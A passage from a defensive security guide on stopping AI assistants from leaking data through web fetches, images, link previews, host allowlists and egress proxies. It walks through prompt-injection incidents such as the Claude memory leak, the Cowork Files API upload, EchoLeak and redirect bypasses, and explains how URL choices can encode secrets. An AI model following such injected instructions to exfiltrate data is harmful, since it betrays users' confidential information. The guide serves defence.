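5. It applies any host lists, along with Anthropic's own restrictions, such as a block on private network addresses.
6. If the address passes, it fetches the page and adds the text to the conversation.

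An address fails step 2 if it appears only in Claude's output, the system prompt, or the output of Anthropic's code execution tool or MCP connector.

An address passes the check only if it was in the conversation before Claude asked for it. The hostile supplier's page can contain instructions for Claude to put the contract price into an address, but the program blocks that address because it has not appeared in the conversation.

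An address can pass the check even if the user did not choose it. Willison (2025) points out in *Claude API* that user messages and tool results may contain untrusted text. A user might paste in a stranger's email, just as the deceived colleague in Anthropic's phishing exercise pasted in a prompt. Tools can also repeat what Claude wrote. If a tool prints the command it received, or quotes it in an error message, an address that Claude composed appears in a tool result, and Anthropic counts it as approved by default.

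### OpenAI's check

OpenAI described its check in January 2026:

1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records the addresses of public pages.
2. When ChatGPT is about to open a page or load an image automatically, a program compares the address with those records.
3. If the exact address is there, the program loads it.
4. If it is not, the program either tells the model to try another website or shows the user a warning. The warning displays the address and explains that it may share data from the conversation. The user can still open it.

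According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT also appears to treat an address in the user's message as safe for the rest of that chat.

If an address matches an approved one, it was public independently of the conversation, so the model cannot have built it from the user's data. A tool that repeats the model's text cannot get an address approved, because the program does not take approved addresses from the conversation.

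However, a public address can contain sensitive data. *The Silent Spill* (2026) measures this problem across public collections of URLs. OpenAI also warns that a match does not make a page's content trustworthy.

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most of the attacks the company knows of fail because the model refuses to comply, and the check handles the rest. The same check covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

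### Legitimate fetches that the checks block

Each check blocks some harmless requests. The table assumes Anthropic's default settings for developers and applies OpenAI's rule as the company describes it.

| Fetch | Anthropic's developer tool | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| A public page whose address the model remembers from training | Refuses until the user or a search supplies the address | Allows if the crawler has recorded it |
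| A page published this morning that web search has found | Allows | Refuses or warns if the crawler has not recorded it |
| A link in a file that Anthropic's MCP connector returned | Refuses | Allows if the crawler has recorded it |
| A court's results page, with a case number that the model added to the address | Refuses | Refuses or warns unless the crawler has recorded it |
| A private sharing link that the user pasted | Allows up to 250 characters | Probably allows for that chat |

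The court's results page is the hardest case. A litigator may want that page, but the case number in its address could reveal which dispute the firm is following. Neither program can determine whether the litigator would object to that disclosure. With Anthropic's tool, the litigator can approve the request by pasting in the full address, so at least a person decides whether to disclose the case number.

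### The July 2026 finding on Claude

Until July 2026, Claude's chat application also accepted links inside pages it had already fetched. The page's owner had written those links, so Claude was not composing addresses, and the check was working as designed. But a page could offer many links, and its owner could learn something by seeing which one Claude requested.

In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb reports that Ayush Paul published a demonstration on July 9. Claude's memories of earlier chats supplied the private data. The test site obtained the user's name, home city and employer through a series of such choices, according to *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026). The site showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so anyone who checked the page in an ordinary browser would not have seen them.

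Anthropic did not pay a bounty, saying that it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by no longer letting web fetch follow links from pages the tool had fetched. The restriction had lacked independence because the site that received the requests had also written the list of approved addresses.

The fix inconveniences ordinary users. If the supplier's page links to a separate document with its delivery terms, the employee may now have to paste that link into the chat before Claude can read it.

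ChatGPT had a similar weakness. OpenAI had restricted the addresses that ChatGPT could open after an earlier leak, but the security company Radware got around the restriction with a fixed set of addresses, one for each letter and digit. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT open links from emails only if they meet certain conditions, such as appearing in a well-known public index.

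#### The developer tools still accept these links

A company that builds its own assistant on Anthropic's platform may not have the July fix. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that its fetch tool gained a URL check on October 7, three months after the finding, and that the check accepts addresses from pages the tool returned earlier. In November 2026, Anthropic still listed earlier web fetch results as an approved source by default, including for Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents.

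Managed Agents does not treat an address as approved if it appears only in an attached document or in the output of a shell command. But the Messages API, the ordinary developer interface, treats addresses in results from the customer's own tools as approved unless the developer excludes those results.

Developers using the Messages API can close these gaps with the `url_sources` parameter. These values exclude both fetched pages and the application's own tools:

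```json
"url_sources": {
  "server_tool_results": {
    "type": "only",
    "tools": [{ "type": "tool_reference", "name": "web_search" }]
  },
  "client_tool_results": { "type": "none" }
}
```

Web fetch then accepts addresses only from user messages and search results. The request must also include the web search tool, or it will fail. Anthropic also offers an `except` filter, but `only` is safer because tools a developer adds later do not automatically become approved sources.

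If a company does not need fetch, an administrator can turn it off for the whole organisation in the Claude Console, an option Anthropic added on October 20. Once it is off, Messages API requests that include the tool fail, and agents in Managed Agents receive an error when they call it.

### How much a choice of address can reveal

Even a strict URL check lets the model choose among approved addresses, and the choice carries information, which is measured in bits. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, and each further bit doubles that number, so a choice among *N* addresses carries at most log₂ *N* bits.

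Without a URL check, the model can write data straight into the address. Anthropic's tool accepts URLs of up to 250 characters. If the scheme and host take up 20, 230 are left for data. If each of these can be any of 64 symbols, it carries 6 bits (2⁶ = 64), so one request can carry up to 230 × 6 = 1,380 bits.

A choice among 36 fixed addresses carries about 5.2 bits of information, and a choice among 1,000 carries about 10. An attacker can obtain sets of this size even under OpenAI's check. Embrace The Red points out that a large blog probably has 36 addresses in the index, one for each letter and digit, and that an attacker could extend the set to thousands.

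Whether a few bits matter depends on the secret. There are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possible ten-letter names, so a random one holds about 47 bits. Five fetches from 1,000 addresses can produce 1,000⁵, or 1,000 trillion, different sequences, enough to give every name its own sequence, while five fetches from 36 addresses can produce only about 60 million.

| What the model can choose | Bits in one fetch | Bits in five fetches | Fetches needed for a random ten-letter name |
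|---|---|---|---|
| 230 free characters | 1,380 | 6,900 | 1 |
| One of 1,000 addresses | 10.0 | 49.8 | 5 |
| One of 36 addresses | 5.2 | 25.8 | 10 |
| One of 2 addresses | 1 | 5 | 48 |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that the attacker sees every request in order, that the model can request the same address more than once, and that the model encodes the secret without mistakes. A model may well make mistakes when converting a name into positions in a list of 1,000 addresses.

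But real secrets often hold much less information than a random name. If an attacker already knows that the deal lawyers' takeover target is one of 500 listed companies, the name holds only about 9 bits. Two fetches, each chosen from 36 addresses, would reveal it, as would one fetch chosen from 1,000. Whether the firm is working on a takeover of one particular company is just one bit. No practical limit on fetches protects a secret that small, so the deal lawyers' files should stay out of any session that can fetch an attacker's pages.

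### Fetch caps, caching and bans on repeat visits

#### Fetch caps

With *k* fetches from *N* addresses, the model can reveal at most *k* × log₂ *N* bits. Halving the number of fetches halves this maximum. To halve it by restricting addresses instead, an administrator would have to cut a list of 1,000 to about 32. A cap on the number of fetches is therefore a useful addition to a URL check.

A cap on the number of requests does very little on its own, because without a URL check a single request has room for 29 random ten-letter names. If the check allows only 36 addresses, each request can leak one letter of a name through the choice of address. A cap of five requests then stops a ten-letter name from leaking in full, although five of its letters could still get out.

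Anthropic's cap for developers is the `max_uses` parameter. It has several limits, according to Anthropic:

- There is no cap unless the developer sets one.
- The cap applies to one turn, which is the work that Claude does in response to a user's message. A conversation of ten turns with a cap of five could therefore include 50 fetches.
- A turn can extend over several requests to the API. Fetches that Claude ran from code in an earlier request do not count towards the cap.
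- Managed Agents does not support the parameter.

Failed fetches count toward the limit, so a hostile page cannot give the model unlimited attempts by sending it to addresses that return errors. The right limit depends on the task. Comparing eight courts' pages for a litigator takes eight fetches, while summarizing one article takes one.

#### Bans on repeat visits

Embrace The Red suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. This would disrupt the simplest encoding, in which each address stands for one letter. For example, the agent could not spell out "Fabrikam", which contains two a's.

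A better code would be almost unaffected. Five different addresses from a set of 1,000 can still produce about 990 trillion sequences, only 1% fewer than before. A ban on repeats helps more when the set is small and the session is long, because the model eventually runs out of addresses. With 36 addresses, it could still reveal about 140 bits in total, or nearly three random ten-letter names, however many fetches the session allowed.

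A ban would not have helped much in the July case either. The test site generated new links as Claude moved through it, so Claude did not have to return to an old address.

The order of requests adds more to what an attacker can learn than repetition does. If the attacker could see which five of 1,000 addresses the model requested, but not their order, the choice would carry about 43 bits, too few to encode a random ten-letter name. Embrace The Red notes that requests may arrive out of order, but an administrator should not rely on this, because an assistant that waits for one page before requesting the next keeps its requests in order.

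#### Caching

A short-term cache has much the same effect as a ban on repeats. If the assistant requests a page that the program fetched a few minutes ago, the program returns the stored copy and the site receives no new request. The first request for each address still goes out, unlike in a system that never fetches live pages.

Anthropic's fetch tool uses a cache by default, and developers can bypass it by setting `use_cache` to false. Anthropic presents the cache as a way to improve speed and says its behaviour may change, so customers should not treat it as a security boundary.

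Caching can also make answers wrong. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a user who asked about a limit in Slack. Claude repeatedly answered 101 rows and 10,000 characters, although Slack's documentation listed 201 rows and 20,000 characters. The most likely cause was an old cached page.

The most useful combination for the litigators is a strict URL check and a cap that matches the task. A ban on repeat fetches would add little protection and would stop them from checking whether a hearing time had changed.

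### Images and link previews

A URL check on the fetch tool does not cover the images that an application loads when it displays an answer. An image address can therefore contain text that the fetch tool would have refused, or exceed the tool's 250-character limit. The application has to run the same check on every image address before it displays the answer.

OpenAI's check covers images, but according to Embrace The Red, the macOS and iOS applications lacked the early version that OpenAI introduced in December 2023. The post warns that individual developers may still not know about the check or may not use it in new features. Administrators should test every application in which staff read answers, including those on phones.

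#### Content security policies

A content security policy is a list of the hosts from which a web page may load images and other content. The website sends the policy to the browser, which enforces it. Microsoft used a content security policy in its 2023 fix to Bing Chat. These policies normally approve whole hosts, so they are weaker than a check on exact addresses.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the difference between permitting a host and permitting an exact address. The trackr.live article *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* explains that hidden instructions led Copilot to put conversation data in an image address. Copilot's image policy blocked outside hosts but permitted some of Microsoft's own, including a Teams link-preview service that would fetch an outside address on the browser's behalf. The data therefore reached the attacker even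 though the browser contacted only a permitted host.

The policy did not check the final destination. A company that runs its own assistant can close this kind of gap by removing from the policy any host that fetches addresses for others. If the assistant does not need to show images from the web, a policy that permits none is simpler and safer.

trackr.live also describes SearchLeak, a later Copilot flaw that depended on the browser displaying an answer while it was still arriving. An application that checks only the finished answer may act too late, because it cannot recall a request that the browser has already sent.

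#### Link previews

A content security policy does not stop link previews in messaging services, because the service's own servers often request the page. The application that posts the answer has to turn previews off. For Slack, Willison (2024) passes on security researcher Johann Rehberger's advice to set `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false in each message the application sends.

Whether link previews expose an agent by default depends on both the agent and the messaging service. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through messaging services, is exposed by default in Telegram. Turning off previews for an application's own messages does not prevent a preview when a colleague copies a link into another chat, so the application should also remove unapproved links from its answers.

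### The law firm's settings

Anthropic controls the URL check and the image policy in Claude's chat application, so the law firm cannot change either. The firm can leave search and fetch on for the litigators and tell them to paste in the exact address of any court page that Claude cannot open. The IT manager still has to test whether Claude refuses to open links from fetched pages and whether images in answers load from outside hosts.

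The firm would have more control if it built a small tool on Anthropic's API to check eight courts' pages every morning. The tool could put the eight addresses in the user message, turn off every other source of addresses and set `max_uses` to eight. It could then display the answer as plain text, without images or links.

Claude could still choose which of the eight pages to open and in what order. The firm could remove that choice by turning off web fetch and having its own program fetch all eight pages in a fixed order and pass the text to Claude. The courts' servers would then receive the same requests every morning, whatever the pages or the client files contained.

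## Writing a list of permitted hosts

A URL check covers only the fetch tool. Code that an assistant runs opens its own connections, so it needs a different limit, usually a host allowlist, which names the only hosts that programs may contact. The list can also serve as a second limit on fetches. But a single badly chosen entry can defeat it, as happened in January 2026 with a host that Anthropic could not leave off Claude Cowork's list.

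### The Files API incident

Cowork's code ran in a virtual machine, and a proxy allowed it to send requests only to hosts on a list. The list included `api.anthropic.com`, the address of Anthropic's developer interface, because Cowork cannot work without it. Any Anthropic customer can upload files to their account through that interface's Files API. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies a customer, and the file goes to that customer's account.

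PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the leak two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. The user had given Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, along with a file from elsewhere that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded one of the documents with that key. The proxy allowed the request because its destination was on the list, so the document ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account. Nobody had to approve any step. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. Opus 4.5 was better at resisting injected instructions but also leaked data in a second test.

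The weakness predated Cowork. Johann Rehberger found it in Claude's chat application and reported it to Anthropic on October 25, 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic closed the report, calling it a model safety issue and not a security vulnerability. After Rehberger published the findings, Anthropic said that such leaks were in scope. Anthropic later placed the fault in the network controls, saying that the standard virtualisation software had held but the allowlist proxy it had written itself had failed.

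Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sender. Anthropic could not run the check on its own servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer. However, code that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy, because the proxy runs inside it.

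Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function that the host offers. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but allowing `api.anthropic.com` had also allowed uploads to any customer's account.

### A procedure for building the list

An administrator can build a list with this in mind as follows:

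1. Start with an empty list.
2. Write down the task that needs a host and the tool that will contact it.
3. Find the exact host name that the task uses.
4. Go through what people can do on that host, and ask whether a stranger could receive data through any of it.
5. If so, narrow the entry or refuse the host.
6. Record the task, the person responsible for the entry and a date for reviewing it. Delete the entry when the task ends.

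Presets make it easy to skip the first step. In Managed Agents, the "limited" network mode allows no hosts until the developer adds some. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, turning on the option for package managers also opens GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where anyone can publish, and Anthropic can change the list. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar preset for Codex's cloud tasks, called "Common dependencies", which includes `google.com` and `azure.com` as well as `github.com`. A developer who used a preset only to install a library would be granting far more access than the installation needs.

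The tool matters in the second step because one entry often opens a host to several tools. In the Claude Desktop set-up for other model providers, when an administrator lists a host so that Claude can read its pages, shell commands in the sandbox can also reach that host and upload whole files to it. In Managed Agents, one list applies to search, fetch and the sandbox.

When the sandbox in Managed Agents refuses a web request because of its host, the error includes the host's name, so an administrator can find the hosts a task needs by doing a trial run with harmless data. The administrator should still investigate each host before adding it to the list, because an injected instruction can produce the same error as a missing entry.

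For the fourth step, PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) offers useful questions. Can any customer of the service get an address under the same domain? Does the service accept data from anyone with an account, so that an attacker could supply the credential? Could an attacker create a page there that collects what others submit? Does someone untrustworthy control the domain? Leaks in other products raise two more questions. Does the host forward visitors to other sites? Does it fetch pages on a visitor's behalf?

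Reviews are necessary because an entry also covers functions that the host adds later. If a documentation site introduces file uploads in March, an assistant that had permission to read the site in January can then upload files to it.

### Hosts that strangers share

Most of the risky entries are for reputable services, which are risky because attackers can open accounts on them too.

| Kind of host | How a stranger could receive data | How to narrow the entry |
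|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | By creating storage under the same parent domain | Name the company's own storage in the host |
| Code hosting | By reading a public project to which the assistant uploads | Check the project and credential in a proxy |
| Package registry | By downloading a package that the assistant publishes | Use an internal mirror |
| Form or document service | By owning the form or document | Usually refuse |
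| Vendor's API | By supplying their own account's key | Pass only the company's credential |
| Site with open redirects | By owning the page to which the site forwards | Check every new destination |

An open redirect is a link on one site that forwards visitors to any address its creator chooses.

#### Cloud storage

Amazon and Microsoft let customers choose part of their storage address, so an entry such as `*.amazonaws.com` permits any customer's storage, including an attacker's. A storage bucket (a container for files) can go on the list if its name is in the host, because the entry then identifies whose storage it is. Some addresses put the bucket's name in the path instead, so every customer's bucket has the same host name. Anthropic blocks several common addresses of this kind in Claude Science's analysis sandbox.

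#### Code and packages

Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript libraries, so a host that seems to be for downloads can also receive data. A company can avoid this with an internal mirror, a server that holds copies of the packages it needs. When an organisation sets a mirror for Python packages in Claude Science, Anthropic removes the corresponding public hosts from the allowlist.

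Code hosting is harder to replace because developers need to upload their work. For Claude Code on the web, Anthropic sends all code-hosting traffic through a proxy that checks the credential, the branch (a named line of changes) and the project that would receive the upload. This resembles the Files API fix, since both proxies check whose account or project a request would reach.

#### Limits on methods and paths

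Some products can limit the types of request sent to a permitted host. Codex can restrict its cloud tasks to GET and two other methods that do not normally submit data. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still carry data in its URL. Coder's *Rules Engine Documentation* describes an engine that checks requests against rules combining a host, a method and a path, and denies any request that matches no rule. An administrator could use such a rule to permit reading a single project on a code host. A proxy must decrypt traffic to enforce a path rule, because it cannot otherwise read the path.

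The host name is not fully reliable either if the proxy does not decrypt traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` in Claude Code can allow data exfiltration, and that code might use domain fronting to reach hosts outside the list. In domain fronting, a connection names a permitted host, but the encrypted request inside it is addressed to another host served by the same network.

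### Matching rules

An administrator who copies a list from one product to another can change which hosts it permits. In the Claude API, an entry for `example.com` in `allowed_domains` also covers `docs.example.com` and every other subdomain, according to Anthropic's *Server tools*. In a Managed Agents environment, the same entry covers only `example.com`. Company firewalls vary too. Cisco's *Wildcards and Destination Lists* describes a product in which every entry automatically includes its subdomains and asterisks do not work.

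| Product | `example.com` permits | `*.example.com` permits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API search and fetch | That host and all its subdomains | Nothing: the API rejects the request |
| Managed Agents environment | That host only | All subdomains, but not `example.com` |
| Claude Desktop with another model provider | That host | All subdomains, but not `example.com` |
| Cisco destination list | That host and all its subdomains | Nothing: the entry does not work |

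If a company moves its list entry for `example.com` from the Claude API to Managed Agents, fetches from `docs.example.com` fail and somebody complains, but this is only an inconvenience. Moving the entry from Managed Agents to the Claude API permits every subdomain and nobody notices, which is serious when customers can create their own subdomains.

In the Claude API, an entry that includes a path, such as `example.com/blog`, works for web search but never matches in web fetch, which compares only the domain. Fetches from the blog would therefore fail if the entry were on an allowlist, and the entry would block no fetches if it were on a list of blocked domains. Earlier Anthropic documentation for web fetch listed paths as supported, so a developer who followed it should check both kinds of list.

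An entry can also be too broad. Adding `com` to a Cisco allowlist permits every address that ends in `.com`. In Claude Code, a wildcard at the end of a name, such as `example.*`, works in rules for the fetch tool but has no effect on sandboxed commands. Such a wildcard is a poor choice even in fetch rules, because a stranger may own `example` under another ending.

#### Look-alike names

Two host names can look identical but belong to different people. Anthropic gives the example of `amazon.com` written with a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin letter. A reviewer who reads the list on a screen may approve the false name, and a program that compares names correctly will then allow requests to that host.

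Anthropic recommends using only ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation) where possible, testing filters with look-alike names, and auditing lists regularly. An administrator can use a script to flag any other character, which is more reliable than careful reading. If the company needs a name in another alphabet, it can store the domain name system's encoded form, which begins with `xn--` and is easy to distinguish from the Latin name it resembles.

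#### A check on only the start of a name

Claude Code's fetch tool could contact a built-in set of trusted sites, including Python's documentation, without asking the user. *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records that the program checked only whether an address started with a trusted name. An attacker could therefore have registered a name such as `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com`, which starts with a trusted name but belongs to whoever owns `example.com`, and Claude Code could have sent requests to the attacker's server without the user's consent.

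The owner of `example.com` can create host names with anything in front of that domain, so a safe check extracts the host from the address and compares the whole name. If subdomains are allowed, the host must end with a dot followed by the permitted name. Without the dot, `notexample.com` would pass as a subdomain of `example.com`.

Anthropic fixed the error in version 1.0.111. The database published the entry on February 3, 2026, and GitHub rated the error's severity 7.1 out of 10. By then, users with automatic updates had the fix, according to GitLab (2026). Companies that install updates by hand should check their version.

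### OpenAI's case against site lists

OpenAI considered using a list of well-known sites for ChatGPT but chose to check exact addresses instead, for two reasons. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. People also visit far more sites than any list can hold, so a strict list would produce frequent false alarms, and users would learn to click through the warnings without thinking.

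The security company Tenable found that ChatGPT's link check always allowed addresses on `bing.com`. Links in Bing's search results use `bing.com` addresses that forward to the sites, so Tenable could bypass the check by getting its own site into those results. Tenable called this "essentially an open redirect as a service".

Anthropic's experience supports the second. Users approved about 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

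These are good reasons not to rely on a site list for a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users. They have much less force when three conditions hold:

- The task is narrow enough that someone can name its hosts in advance.
- The program checks each redirect's destination against the list before following it, as Claude Desktop does for fetches in Chat and Cowork.
- The program refuses an unlisted host without offering the user a way to approve it.

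Claude Code does not meet the third condition by default. In an interactive session in the ordinary mode, Claude Code prompts the developer when a sandboxed command tries to reach a new host, and choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" keeps the host open in future sessions. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the command can reach unlisted hosts without a prompt. Setting `strictAllowlist` to true makes Claude Code block unlisted hosts in every mode. An organisation can go further with `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which also ignores hosts that developers have added themselves.

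Blocking unlisted hosts without asking the user for approval suits people who cannot judge a technical request. Cowork's typical user is not a programmer, and Anthropic argues that when approving an exception takes expertise the user lacks, the administrator should set an absolute limit that is always on. Some legitimate requests will fail, so users need to know who owns the list and how quickly that person can respond.

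OpenAI's address check can let an assistant read pages on millions of sites, but it does not control what a shell command uploads. A host list can control the shell, just as it controlled fetches in Lan and colleagues' experiment, but it would make open-ended research almost impossible. The law firm's litigators need the address check when they research a new point of law and a host list for routine jobs that run code.

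### Six requests at the law firm

The law firm is turning its morning check of court pages into an agent that runs on Managed Agents. The agent reads the courts' hearing lists, compares them with a file of the firm's cases and writes a report. The case file reveals which disputes the firm is working on, so the IT manager chooses limited networking and starts with an empty list of permitted hosts. Staff then ask for six hosts. The court, the translation company and the firm's bucket below are invented.

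| Request | Purpose | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hearings.court.example` | Read hearing lists | Accept | The court publishes everything on the site, and strangers cannot post there or read its logs |
| `*.amazonaws.com` | Save the report in the firm's storage | Narrow to the firm's bucket | The wildcard would also permit an attacker's bucket |
| `github.com` | Use the firm's report templates | Narrow by attaching the one repository | The agent can read an attached repository without the host being on the list |
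| `api.translate.example` | Translate foreign judgments | Refuse for now | The service accepts any customer's key |
| `docs.google.com` | Read the rota of lawyers on duty | Refuse | The host also serves forms that anyone can create; staff can attach the rota as a file |
| `bing.com` | Search for court notices | Refuse | The search tool runs on Anthropic's servers, and Bing's links forward to other sites |

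The first request originally named `court.example`. In Managed Agents, that entry would not have covered the hearing lists. A hurried administrator might have replaced it with `*.court.example`, but the IT manager instead checks which host serves the lists and enters that name. The other seven courts need the same check, because one of them might publish its lists through a commercial service that strangers can also use.

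The translation service has the same weakness as the Files API. An injected instruction could supply another customer's key, which would send the text to that customer's account. The firm can permit the host once it has a proxy that passes only the firm's own key. Until then, a lawyer can have the judgment translated separately and attach the result.

The search tool will be less useful than staff expect, because in this mode Anthropic omits results from hosts that are not on the list. The agent can search the courts' sites but cannot discover a new one, which is acceptable for a report on eight known courts.

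With the bucket included, the configuration for the first court is:

```yaml
networking:
  type: limited
  allowed_hosts:
    - hearings.court.example
    - lawfirm-reports.s3.eu-west-2.amazonaws.com
```

The IT manager leaves the package manager option off and records an owner for each entry. The head of litigation owns the court entry, and the IT manager owns the bucket entry. Both entries are due for review in three months, or earlier if the job changes.

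The bucket is the riskier of the two. Its access rules must prevent outsiders from reading it, and the agent's credential must not be able to change those rules or make a file public. Amazon also serves many customers' buckets from shared servers, so domain fronting is a concern if the sandbox's proxy relies on the host name a program supplies. The firm can avoid both problems by leaving the bucket off the list and having its own program collect the finished report from the session.

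## Routing fetches and code through a controlled proxy

A list of permitted hosts limits an assistant only if a program applies it to every connection. Anthropic runs that program for the court agent on Managed Agents. If the law firm moves the agent to a server in its own office, the agent's code runs in a sandbox and the firm controls everything between the sandbox and the internet. The firm then has to run the egress proxy itself and stop code from bypassing it. Because the office server can reach the firm's document store and accounts system, a badly designed proxy could also give the agent access to them.

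### Closing the direct route

Many programs use a proxy only when they are configured to. Apache Magpie's *egress-gateway* describes a small open-source proxy of this kind. Tools find it through the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`, and it rejects unlisted hosts before opening a connection. But code that ignores these variables and connects directly bypasses the proxy.

The network has to make the proxy unavoidable. The firm can put the sandbox on a private network where it can reach only the proxy, so a program that ignores the proxy gets an error. simedw (2026), in *proxy agents*, explains why the firewall and the proxy are both necessary. The firewall ensures that programs use the proxy, but a firewall rule that opens `api.anthropic.com` permits every operation there with any customer's credential.

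Vercel, a cloud company that runs customers' code in sandboxes, controls network traffic without relying on proxy settings. The host machine redirects all outbound TCP connections (the kind that web traffic normally uses) and name lookups through a firewall outside the virtual machine (Tuttle, 2026, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*). Even code with full control of the virtual machine cannot change the firewall's rules.

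If a sandbox shares the host's network, code inside it can list the host's network interfaces and contact internal services. gilesknap's *Leave network egress open; egress filtering is out of scope* (2026) records that a small open-source sandbox project for Claude Code accepted this exposure in May and left filtering to an outer container. By June 18, the project restricted network access by default.

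Codex has separate settings for network access and for its proxy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the proxy is off by default. If a developer turns on network access for commands but not the proxy, the commands can contact any host directly. Turning on the proxy alone does not give commands network access.

### One request, step by step

The court agent's code asks for `https://hearings.court.example/today`. A proxy that decrypts traffic could handle the request like this:

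```text
fetch(sandbox, address, redirects_left = 5):
    url  = parse(address)
    host = normalise(url.host)
    refuse if url.scheme is not "https" or url.port is not 443
    refuse if host is not on the list for this sandbox

    ips = look_up(host)                  # the proxy's own resolver
    refuse if ips is empty
    refuse if any of ips is not a public address

    connection = connect(ips[0], 443)    # no second lookup
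    refuse if the certificate does not belong to host
    response = get(connection, url)

    if response is a redirect:
        refuse if redirects_left is 0
        next = full_address(response.location, url)
        return fetch(sandbox, next, redirects_left - 1)
    return response
```

Any error or timeout counts as a refusal. A proxy that does not decrypt traffic makes the same checks on the host, port and network address, then relays the encrypted data. It cannot detect a redirect, but the program in the sandbox has to send a new request to follow one, and the proxy repeats its checks on that request.

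#### Reading the host name once

The proxy extracts the host once and uses the same value in every later step. If the software that checks the name and the software that connects interpret it differently, the check can approve a permitted host while the connection goes elsewhere. SecurityWeek reports that the researcher Aonan Guan found a flaw of this kind in the local proxy of Claude Code's sandbox. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* dates the flaw to October 20, 2025, when the sandbox became generally available. Anthropic said it had found and fixed the problem before Guan's report, and released the fix in version 2.1.88 in March 2026.

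A proxy should reject a host name that contains invalid characters, because repairing the name creates another chance for two programs to parse it differently.

#### Checking the list before looking up the name

To connect to a host, a program needs its numerical network address, which the domain name system (DNS) supplies. The lookup can reach a server that the domain's owner runs. The owner can then read whatever the program put in front of the domain, such as a client's surname, even if the program never connects to the host.

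Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, had this gap in its sandboxes for AI agents. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records that the host allowlist covered web requests but not DNS, so the sandbox's name server forwarded lookups for any name. The flaw was introduced in version 0.13.0 and fixed in 0.33.0. Willison (2025) describes httpjail, an open-source filter for coding agents that then allowed all DNS traffic by default.

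The pseudocode prevents this because the sandbox has no name server of its own and the proxy looks up a host only after finding it on the list. Vercel applies one domain policy to both connections and lookups. A wildcard entry weakens the protection, because the owner of `example.com` can receive lookups for any name that `*.example.com` permits.

Other kinds of traffic can also carry data, including ICMP, the protocol the "ping" command uses to test whether a machine responds. According to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-12539*, Docker Sandboxes applied its ICMP block only when it created a network, and the block was missing after the background program restarted. An administrator who tested the sandbox before a restart would not have found the problem. Docker's *Policies* now describes the web proxy on the host as the only way out, with UDP and ICMP blocked, though administrators can open other TCP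 connections by listing an exact address and port.

The list can differ between sandboxes and between stages of a job. *Smokescreen*, an open-source proxy from the payments company Stripe, identifies each client by its certificate and applies that client's list. In Codex's cloud tasks, the set-up stage can use the network to install software, and the agent then works offline by default. OpenAI also removes the secrets configured for set-up before the agent starts. The law firm could likewise install its agent's libraries before putting the case file in the sandbox.

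#### Refusing internal addresses

MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* defines SSRF as a weakness that lets an attacker make a server send requests to destinations the attacker chooses. The server usually has more access than the attacker. An egress proxy is such a server because it accepts requests from code the firm does not trust and may be able to reach machines that the code cannot. Without an address check, the sandboxed agent could use the proxy to fetch a page from the document store.

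Checking the host name does not prevent this on its own, because the owner of a public name can point it at an internal address. The proxy therefore has to check the result of the lookup. These are the main ranges to refuse:

| Address range | What a request could reach |
|---|---|
| `10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12`, `192.168.0.0/16` | Private networks, such as the firm's office |
| `fc00::/7` | Private networks that use IPv6, the newer address format |
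| `127.0.0.0/8`, `::1` | Programs on the proxy's own machine |
| `169.254.0.0/16`, `fe80::/10` | Neighbouring machines and, in many clouds, the metadata service |

A cloud machine can query a metadata service for information about itself, and the service may also supply temporary credentials for the customer's account. Programs on the same machine are also attractive targets because many do not require a password, as OWASP (2024) warns. By default, Smokescreen accepts only publicly routable addresses. This is safer than listing blocked ranges by hand, because the same internal address can be written in several ways and a handmade list may miss one.

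Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tested how readily models make such requests. Their ticket-sales assistant could fetch any address, and an administrative service on the same machine accepted only local requests. In April 2026, they tried four kinds of direct request, ten times each, on seven models. Llama 3.3 70B complied in all 40 of its trials, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

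The researchers then put a list of permitted addresses in the system prompt. The list stopped the direct requests on every model, but Llama still complied in ten of ten trials when the instructions were in a customer review that the assistant read. A list in the prompt can therefore fail completely on a model that readily follows planted instructions. Llama had complied in six of ten trials without the list, but the planted text also differed between the two tests, so the results do not show that the list made Llama worse.

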